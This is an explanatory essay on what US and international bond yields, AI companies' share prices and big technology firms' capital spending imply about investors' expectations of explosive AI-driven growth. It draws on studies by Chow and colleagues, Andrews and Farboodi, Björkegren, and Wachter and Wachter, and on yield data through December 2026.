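In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that borrowing by AI companies was probably already raising interest rates, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI will affect interest rates.

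People may save less as soon as they expect to be rich, whereas firms raise rates only when they start to borrow and build. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) mention in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that good news about AI might even lead firms to wait for more information before starting projects they cannot reverse, which would lower rates for a while. Heavy borrowing is also ambiguous evidence of expected explosive growth, because companies that expect only large profits from AI may borrow just as much.

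### If investors are unsure

Few investors can be certain about AI, and uncertainty greatly weakens the signal from interest rates. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth and otherwise expect 2 percent. Average expected growth is then 7.6 percent, so the formula without its uncertainty term would put the real rate at 8.6 percent, or 5.6 points above normal. With uncertainty included, the real rate on a 30-year bond would rise by only about 0.7 points.

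The reason is that a bond gets nearly all its value from futures in which people still need the money. The calculation does not come from Chow and colleagues, but it uses the same theory:

1. If growth stays ordinary, the right to receive $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today.
2. If growth explodes soon, that right is worth only a few cents, which the calculation rounds down to nothing.
3. An investor who gives the explosion a probability p therefore pays (1−p) × $41. With p at 20 percent, that is $33.
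4. Spread over 30 years, this lower price raises the yield by −ln(1−p)/30.

The yield rises by 0.7 percentage points if the probability is 20 percent, 2.3 points if it is 50 percent and 7.7 points if it is 90 percent. The calculation assumes that the investors who set bond prices would share in the new wealth, that the bond is certain to pay, and that AI does not change the yield in any other way. It leaves out borrowing by firms, which could raise yields further.

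It also assumes that the explosion comes early. If the explosion starts late, people are not yet as rich when the bond pays out, and the $100 is still worth something to them. After 20 years of 30 percent growth, the payment is worth less than 1 percent of what it would be with ordinary growth. After ten years it is worth 9 percent, and after five years 30 percent. The table shows the increase in the 30-year yield, in percentage points, when γ is 1. The second column ignores any value the payment still has after the explosion.

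| Chance of explosive growth | Payment worth nothing | Starts in 10 years | Starts in 20 years | Starts in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 100% | No limit | 16.2 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

Explosive growth that starts after 30 years has no effect on the 30-year bond in the calculation. Ten-year bonds are a better test of whether investors expect explosive growth very soon, because any loss of value is spread over fewer years. A 20 percent chance that explosive growth starts in five years raises the ten-year yield by 1.5 percentage points, twice as much as it raises the 30-year yield.

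Chow and colleagues made their own estimate with a model in which transformative AI could arrive in any year. They took the yearly chances from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, starting at 2 percent and rising to 4 percent by the late 2030s. They assumed that if the technology arrived, there would be a 15 percent chance of human extinction, and that otherwise the economy would grow 30 percent a year. In this model the 30-year real rate is 5.9 percent, which is 3.1 points higher than the 2.8 percent it would be if transformative AI were impossible. The forecast implies about a 63 percent chance that the technology arrives within 30 years, for which the simple formula gives a similar increase of 3.3 points.

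The chance of extinction hardly matters in their model. Raising it from zero to certainty, if transformative AI arrives, moves the real rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The arrival date matters far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the main forecast) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
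| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The last two figures depend on Chow and colleagues' assumption that the same yearly odds continue after the date given, which turns a 50 percent chance by 2027 into a 98 percent chance over 30 years. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of explosive growth within five years and no chance after that should expect 30-year yields to rise by only about 2.3 points.

Fear of a bad outcome can also limit the rise in interest rates. When Chow and colleagues added a 20 percent chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the main forecast raised the 30-year rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

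Bond yields can therefore rule out a confident expectation of explosive growth much more easily than a belief that it has a modest chance. If investors were 90 percent sure that it would come within 20 years, yields would be higher by nearly 6 points or more, which would be hard to miss. A 20 percent chance, the break-even point in the bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's, would add at most 0.7 points. The US 30-year real yield rose by about 2 points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues thought was likely due to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, so an effect a third as large could easily go unnoticed. Halperin similarly said in the Mercatus Center interview that interest rates mainly rule out extreme growth on a short horizon, and that even an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect.

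### Evidence from 89 countries

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. They used surveys in which professional forecasters in 89 countries, over about 30 years, predicted growth and inflation for the next decade. For 14 countries, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they took the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected and an estimate of default risk.

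The table shows how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rose, on average, when expected growth was one point higher. In each pair, the first number is for expected GDP growth and the second is for expected consumption growth.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.42 and 0.23 |
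| Changes over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.33 and 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.89 and 0.82 |

All the estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because fixed errors in measuring a country's real rate cancel out. The estimates based on changes average 0.53. At that ratio, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 percentage points to real interest rates.

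Newer estimates are higher. In March 2026 Halperin described the relationship as roughly one for one, but his best estimate from the paper implies that interest rates rise about 1.4 points for each point of growth. The same acceleration would then add about 40 points to rates. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lowest of these predictions is far outside historical experience.

However, expected growth explains only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in real rate changes. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because interest-rate data are unreliable in turbulent periods. Most results remain significant when they include these cases, but the evidence still comes from small changes in expectations, and a jump to 30 percent growth would be far larger.

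They also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But neighbouring data points cover many of the same years, and the four economies often grow and slow down together, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Other slow changes, such as ageing populations, could also affect both growth and interest rates. The 2023 draft described plans for a stronger test of cause and effect, based on news about patents, but gave no results.

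### Why earlier studies found a weak link

Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies that found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates. In *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated*, Cowen (2024) says that one of them, by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, concludes that productivity is not a convincing driver of real rates "over long spans".

Chow and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on measurement. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to guess what inflation investors expected, usually from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US prices had risen 3.7 percent over the past year, but forecasters expected them to rise only 2.7 percent over the next. A researcher who used the past figure would have put the real rate one percentage point too low, which is a larger error than the effect of a 20 percent chance of explosive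 growth.

Old government bonds were also risky. In Schmelzing's data, real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay. If this risk declined over the centuries, the decline would have lowered interest rates while growth was speeding up, hiding any link between growth and rates.

Short-term rates can also mislead because central banks raise them to fight inflation. This makes borrowing more expensive and slows growth, so high rates go with low growth for a year or two. Chow and colleagues therefore look at bonds of ten years or more, which current central bank policy should affect less.

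These are good reasons to prefer the newer data, but they are not conclusive. The data on inflation-linked bonds cover only a few decades, during which growth in rich countries barely changed. The older data include the Industrial Revolution, but even that raised growth by only about 2 percentage points over more than a century. The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that higher expected growth raises real rates, but the case for expecting rates above 15 or 30 percent depends mainly on theory.

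### Why share prices are a less clear signal

The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates, even though these companies would earn much of the money from explosive growth. The prospect of either explosive growth or extinction raises interest rates, but the two can push share prices in opposite directions, since shares would be worthless if everyone died. High share prices could therefore mean that investors expect great profits, or just that they worry less about disaster.

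AI companies might also fail to keep the profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote their 2023 draft, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns. A government might seize a company that built transformative AI. The winner could also be a company whose shares are not on the stock market. Or profits could rise without explosive growth, if AI let firms replace workers at slightly lower cost.

Even if shareholders did receive the gains, faster growth would not necessarily make shares more valuable. A share is worth its future dividends, which investors discount at the interest rate plus the equity premium, the extra return they demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever, the price per dollar of next year's dividend is

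1/(ρ + e + (γ−1)·g)

where e is the equity premium. Growth appears twice, because it raises future dividends by g but also raises the interest rate by γg. With impatience of 1 percent and an equity premium of 3 percent, the prices are:

| γ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $67 |
| 1 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $17 | $11 |

Faster growth raises share prices if γ is below 1 and lowers them if it is above 1. The 2023 draft states this condition the wrong way round, although its example is correct. Shares would rise under the draft's average estimate of γ, 0.53, but fall under the later figure of about 1.4. Faster growth raises real interest rates in both cases.

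## What interest rates have done

Real interest rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues first argued that bond investors were dismissing transformative AI. In May 2023, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded about 1.6 percent a year above inflation. On 2 December 2026 it yielded 3.28 percent, roughly the highest in two decades. But if investors were certain of 30 percent growth, the yield would be near 31 percent. The increase since May 2023 is only about 6 percent of the increase needed to reach that level.

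### The record since 2021

The table's monthly averages come from two series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database: *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025). The daily figures for August and December 2026 come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The ten-year figure for December 2025 follows from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), which reports a rise of 1.06 percentage points over the next twelve months.

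| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% |
| May 2023 | 1.36% | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| December 2025 | 1.85% | 2.58% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

More than half of the rise in the 30-year yield since late 2021 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. After that, yields climbed unevenly. The 30-year yield averaged 2.62 percent in March 2026, peaking at 2.78 percent on 27 March according to Convex Trade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). It passed 3 percent at the end of July.

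EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026) reports that by mid-November the economist Robin Brooks was describing 10-year and 30-year real yields as the highest in more than two decades. Yearly averages support this for long bonds. Inflation-protected bonds with more than ten years left yielded 3.29 percent on 2 December. According to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026), they averaged 3.47 percent in 2001 and 3.13 percent in 2002, then much less for the rest of that decade. The claim is weaker for ten-year bonds. Their real yield has only just returned to its November 2008 average of 2.89 percent, when investors in the financial crisis were selling even safe bonds to raise cash.

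Real rates are high by recent standards, but long bonds yielded even more in 2000, an average of 3.96 percent. That was the height of the boom in internet shares, yet few people expected explosive growth.

### What the rise would mean if AI were the only cause

Suppose investors saw no chance of explosive growth at first, and that AI is the only reason yields have risen since. Since explosive growth would make a bond's payment almost worthless, a rise of Δy in its yield implies a probability of

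p = 1 − e^(−N·Δy)

where N is the number of years until the bond pays. The 30-year yield has risen by 1.68 percentage points since May 2023, so N·Δy is 30 × 0.0168 = 0.504, and p is 40 percent.

| Bond and starting date | Rise to 2 December 2026 | Implied chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year, from November 2021 | 3.72 points | 67% |
| 30-year, from May 2023 | 1.68 points | 40% |
| 30-year, from December 2025 | 0.70 points | 19% |
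| 10-year, from May 2023 | 1.55 points | 14% |
| 10-year, from December 2025 | 1.06 points | 10% |

Ten-year bonds give lower figures because only explosive growth within the next ten years affects them. If that growth started in five years, a ten-year bond's payment would keep some of its value, and the rise in rates since May 2023 would imply a 20 percent chance instead of 14. The ten-year and longer bonds would then both fit a 20 percent chance that explosive growth starts in five years and another 20 percent chance that it starts in 15.

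How much rates appear to have risen because of AI depends on the starting date. Measuring from 2021 attributes to AI a rise that came mostly from the fight against inflation, while measuring from 2000 shows no rise at all. Chow and colleagues avoid choosing a date by using a model to estimate what the 30-year real rate would be if transformative AI were impossible. Their estimate is 2.8 percent. The current rate is about half a point higher, which in their model corresponds to a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. But their baseline may be too high, because the monthly average of the 30-year real rate never reached 2.8 percent between February 2010 and May 2026 and was below 2 percent for most of that time.

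Any of these figures could be too low, since other forces may have been holding yields down. Still, it would be remarkable if bond investors believed there was a 40 percent chance of explosive growth, and there are several more ordinary explanations for the rise in yields.

### Expected central bank policy

Higher expected inflation does not explain the rise in yields. Economists estimate investors' expected inflation by subtracting the yield on an inflation-protected bond (the real yield) from the yield on an ordinary bond of the same length. In the year to 2 December, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.96 percentage points to 5.07 percent, slightly less than the real yield did, so the gap narrowed to 2.16 points. In September, Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) likewise found that most of the rise in the ten-year yield since late February was in the real yield.

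The Federal Reserve has become more willing to raise interest rates. The overnight rate it controls rose from 3.63 percent in early August to 3.89 percent in early December, and futures prices at that point implied a 93 percent chance of another quarter-point increase within the month. Investors can make a series of short-term loans instead of buying a long-term bond, so the bond's yield rises when they expect higher overnight rates. They also usually want an extra return, called the term premium, for locking up their money while rates might change.

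Nobody can observe the term premium directly, so statistical models estimate it from past yields. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three such models, ACM, KW and CR, for the period from 31 December 2025 to 16 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), higher expected short-term rates account for nearly all of the rise in the ten-year yield in ACM and CR, while the term premium accounts for slightly less than half of it in KW.

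More recent figures for the CR model, which Christensen and Rudebusch developed, are in the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* (2026):

| | 20 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.17% | 5.04% | +0.87 |
| Expected overnight rate, average over ten years | 3.06% | 3.72% | +0.66 |
| Term premium | 1.11% | 1.31% | +0.20 |

A short campaign against inflation would raise expected rates for a year or two and leave later rates unchanged. In the CR model, the expected average for the next two years rose by 1.06 points, from 3.42 to 4.48 percent. By subtraction, the expected average for the following eight years rose from 2.97 to 3.53 percent. Those later years account for about two thirds of the 0.66-point rise in the ten-year average, so most of the rise reflects investors expecting rates to stay higher.

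Lawler similarly thought bond prices pointed to a higher "neutral" real rate than the median Fed policymaker expects. The neutral rate is the one that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If so, central bank policy is only part of the explanation, because something must have persuaded investors that the economy will support higher rates for a decade.

### Stronger ordinary growth

Faster growth could raise yields this much without being explosive. Chow and colleagues' estimates imply that real rates rise by about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points for each extra point of expected growth. If growth expectations alone explained the 0.70-point rise in the 30-year yield since December 2025, investors would now expect growth to be 0.5 to 1.3 points faster than they did then. If they explained the whole rise since May 2023, expected growth would have increased by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Adding that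 to growth of 2 percent gives 3.2 to 5.2 percent, which includes the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable forecast with AI.

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) quotes Max Kitson, a strategist at Barclays, who named relatively strong growth, especially in the United States, as an important cause of the rise in rates. US GDP grew quickly in the third quarter. But the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, and surveyed experts expect long-run growth only half a percentage point above official forecasts. That extra growth would be enough to explain the 2026 rise only if rates respond to growth as strongly as the highest estimate suggests.

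### Borrowing by AI companies and governments

Interest rates can also rise because more borrowers want the same savings. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes higher interest rates to this borrowing. Lawler noted that expected real rates began to rise at about the time the industry's actual and projected borrowing surged, although the timing does not prove that one caused the other.

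The US government borrows far more than the AI companies do. Its deficit for 2026 is about $1.9 trillion, or 6 percent of GDP, while the companies' bond sales come to roughly $350 billion a year, based on the first seven and a half months. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) compared saving and investment across the US economy and concluded that yields were rising mainly because of the deficit, not the AI boom. Brooks added in a later post that companies' borrowing was far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing was large by historical standards.

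These comparisons are about the amount of borrowing, but only a change can explain a rise in yields. The deficit was already close to its present size in 2025, while AI companies have more than doubled their bond sales. They have also been spending cash they could otherwise have lent. But each year's deficit adds to the government's debt, and investors may start to worry about the total even if the deficit stays the same.

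Yields have risen abroad too. In August, ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. An investment manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than spending on AI. Central banks have also stopped the government bond purchases that used to hold yields down. American borrowing could have contributed to the rise in Europe, because investors can move money between countries. But the fact that yields have risen in several countries makes it less likely that AI is the only cause.

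### The sell-off of November 2026

AI companies' shares fell sharply in the first week of November, after the US midterm elections raised fears of stricter regulation and slower permits for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) treated the sell-off as a natural experiment. If the AI boom had pushed up long-term yields, bad news for AI should have brought them down.

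Brooks looked mainly at the "10y10y forward" yield, the rate investors can lock in today for a ten-year loan starting in ten years. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward yield did not. Brooks concluded that it had risen because investors wanted compensation for the growing risk in US public finances.

The jobs figures on 6 November were a second piece of evidence. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, and forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks reasoned that if investors thought US growth depended heavily on AI, fear about AI should have made them react less.

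Brooks's conclusion is broader than the claim the experiment tests. A boom in borrowing over the next few years should mainly affect yields for those years, which did fall. Doubts about explosive growth would affect the forward yield only slightly. If the sell-off had reduced the chance of explosive growth starting in five years from 20 to 18 percent, the same calculation as before implies that the ten-year yield would have fallen by 0.16 points and the forward yield by 0.08 points. Other news could easily hide a change that small in a single week.

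Brooks's explanation also fits poorly with two of Lawler's three models, because fear about public finances should raise the term premium. But the models divide up the yield for the next ten years, while Brooks's forward rate covers the ten years after that. Deficits could be pushing up the more distant rates while growth, investment and central bank policy push up the nearer ones. That would fit the pattern in 2026, when ten-year real yields rose by 1.06 points and 30-year yields by only 0.70. An expectation of explosive growth within a few years would also raise ten-year yields more, so the pattern does not rule out AI as a cause. The US Treasury has also complicated the comparison by buying back more of its long-dated bonds than investors expected, which Brooks saw as an attempt to hold down yields.

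### Bond yields around AI releases

Researchers can test whether yields move when news about AI arrives, without explaining the whole rise. Andrews and Farboodi did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose companies whose models consistently ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected bonds and on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell. This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts if new models lead investors to expect faster growth.

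Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the 30 releases and later around the other 13. They counted the 17 as good news about the speed of progress. Yields fell clearly only around these good-news releases.

Many other events move bond yields, so they tested whether the declines could be due to chance:

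1. They picked random dates in place of the real ones, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated this 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.
2. They kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's.
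3. They ranked the releases by how much the Metaculus forecast moved and by how much yields moved, and checked whether the two rankings agreed.

The table gives the p-values for the first two tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as significant. These p-values include a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once. The windows run for 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

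| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the ranking test, yields tended to fall more when expectations shifted further towards earlier AI. The p-value was 0.003 for the shorter window but 0.441 for the longer one. The evidence that yields fall within about three weeks of a good-news release is therefore fairly strong, but it weakens as the window gets longer.

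The pattern keeps its direction when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one, two or three releases. Its direction therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4 and the first Claude model, which both appeared on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi also find that the declines in long-term bond yields around good-news releases remain significant when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, or when they draw the random dates from days with Fed meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences.

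### How much the declines could mean

Using a standard model in which γ is 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release reduced either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the totals are 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. A change in the probability of extinction or abundance would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, but the longer-term ordinary bonds gained more, so such a change cannot fully explain the results.

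A loss of 1.47 percentage points would erase most of the 2 percent growth that official forecasters expect. Three years of rapid AI progress seems unlikely to have made investors that pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large, and they consider theories in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth, for instance by making rich savers richer.

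There are other reasons for caution. If investors were reacting to the speed of AI progress, yields should have risen around the bad-news releases, but they did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were less good rather than bad. The Metaculus forecast for human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases. But that forecast barely moved after 2023, so the comparison rests on a few early releases. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price also showed no clear response to either kind of release, which is odd if the news was important enough to move the whole bond market.

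The releases are also so close together that few ordinary days remain for comparison. Windows of 61 trading days around each of 30 dates add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate overlapping windows, but it can fully separate them only if every release has the same effect and those effects add up.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in that study are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

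Long-term Treasury yields fell by about ten basis points around the release of closed models and rose by about ten around the release of open ones, within 15 trading days on each side. The effect for both kinds together was close to zero. The difference between the two is the more reliable finding, because in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish the rise around open models from the general upward trend in yields.

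If investors were reacting only to AI's growing abilities, open and closed models should move yields in the same direction. They use similar technology, and the Metaculus forecasts for general AI moved by similar amounts around both. Open models tend to be less capable, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best existing model explained the difference. Whether an open model came from China didn't matter either.

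Investors might care about who will profit. Open models could spread the gains across many firms and lead them to borrow for their own AI projects, which would raise yields, while closed models could concentrate the gains in a few technology companies. With fewer than 50 releases, there is also a real danger that the dates coincided with unrelated bond market movements.

The two studies also conflict on one point: Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly when the Metaculus forecast moved closer, while Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast closer and those that pushed it back. Björkegren used an earlier and broader set of models, which may explain the disagreement. But if adding or removing a couple of dozen releases can change the answer, neither study can establish how bond investors respond to AI progress. Both samples also end in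 2025, before real yields rose sharply and AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

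## What share prices and AI investment imply

Share prices are a less clear signal than bond yields, because faster growth also raises the rate at which investors discount future profits. Whether shares gain depends on how much of the growth reaches listed companies, as a simple formula shows:

price = profit / (discount rate − profit growth)

Profit here means what a company can pay its shareholders over the next year, after paying for new investment. The discount rate is again the safe real interest rate plus the equity premium. The formula assumes that profit grows at a constant rate forever, and it works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate.

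Suppose a share earns $10 a year. Investors then learn that the economy will grow 3 percentage points faster from now on, and the discount rate rises by 2 points. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Discount rate | Profit growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 8% | 3% | $200 |
| Profits of listed companies keep up with the economy | 10% | 6% | $250 |
| Profits of listed companies grow only 1 point faster | 10% | 4% | $167 |

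The economy speeds up equally in both cases, but shares gain 25 percent in one and lose 17 percent in the other.

Listed companies could fall behind because new firms take their customers. The gains could also go to private companies. Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its founders, staff and private investors had received nearly all of the rise in its value. Competition can pass the gains to customers instead. If an AI system saves a law firm $100,000 a year, a seller with no rivals could charge almost that much for it. If several companies sell equally good systems, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and the law firm or its clients keep the difference. Governments could also take a share through taxes.

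### What five companies are spending

Investment shows how much demand managers expect, because they lose money if the demand does not appear. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of five US technology companies to estimate how much AI will add to GDP.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
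|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The total was equivalent to 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and should reach about 2.4 percent in 2026. Spending on telecommunications networks peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. The 2026 figures come mostly from the companies' own forecasts. None of the companies had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from signed contracts, leases and recent trends.

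### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies are investing correctly, so that the last dollar they spend just breaks even. They then ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the spending:

1. Before the boom, the companies spent just enough to replace equipment as it wore out. If a quarter of it wears out each year, spending of $155 billion implies a capital stock of $620 billion.
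2. In the model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to productivity. If productivity becomes x times as high, they want x times as much capital.
3. From 2024 to 2027, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock once, expand the stock to x times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years. As a multiple of the original stock, this costs 0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x.
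4. Their spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock. Solving for x gives about 2.7.

Total factor productivity (A) in the AI sector rises 1.9-fold. Once firms have built the extra capital, the sector produces about 2.7 times as much, the same effect as multiplying its workforce by that number.

This estimate depends on spending that has not happened yet. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the factor would be 2.4. If AI capital lost only 15 percent of its value a year, because buildings and power lines outlast chips, the factor would be 2.2. Higher prices also account for some of the spending. Meta, for example, cited higher component prices as one reason for raising its 2026 spending forecast, and paying more for the same chips does not suggest that the chips have become more productive.

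### Added GDP by 2030

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column converts their totals into compound growth over seven years. This growth is in addition to ordinary growth.

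| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Added GDP | AI's share of output | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | 6.8 points |

The study's abstract gives a top figure of 58 percentage points for the singularity scenario, but its introduction gives about 40. The detailed results support 58. The introduction may confuse this figure with AI's share of output, which is 39 percent.

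Only the moderate scenario comes directly from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than inferring them from companies' spending. Even the moderate result is far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent over ten years.

Growth in the singularity scenario could be explosive for a short time. Raising added GDP from 5.4 to 58.2 percent in two years would require growth of 22 percent a year. But firms could not build the necessary capital that fast. When Wachter and Wachter assume that firms close a third of the gap each year, added GDP is still approaching 58 percent in 2032.

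Amodei's forecasts go further. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers who would each produce $175,000 a year. Together they would add $52 trillion to annual output, more than the US economy produces now. The AI sector would need about three more jumps after the first, one more than in the singularity scenario.

### Later jumps and the return on shares

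Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of further jumps in productivity after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of its price. They assume that investors demand a real return of about 8 percent, the sum of the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds and an equity premium of 5 percent. By the share-price formula, dividends must then grow by about 7 percent a year. Each jump raises productivity by 169 percent, so a chance of about 4 percent a year that a jump occurs produces average growth of 7 percent.

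Outcomes vary widely around the average. If a jump has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 44 percent chance that none happens in 20 years. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80 percent of simulations range from 5 to 58 percent. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231 percent, and the middle 80 percent range from 58 to 440 percent.

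The 4 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. An equity premium of 3 percent instead of 5 would reduce it to less than 3 percent. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI, although dividends grew before AI mattered. In the model that Wachter and Wachter use for interest rates, a greater chance of jumps has no effect on the ratio of share prices to dividends, because the discount rate rises as much as expected growth. If that model is right, high share prices alone provide no information about the chance of a jump, and the estimate depends on the return that investors are assumed to demand.

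The same model shows how a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump would affect the safe real interest rate and the equity premium. The table uses a risk aversion (γ) of 3.

| | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI jumps | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| AI sector stays at its moderate size | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| AI sector stays at its transformative size | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| AI sector stays at its singularity size | 4.18% | 1.00% |
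| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

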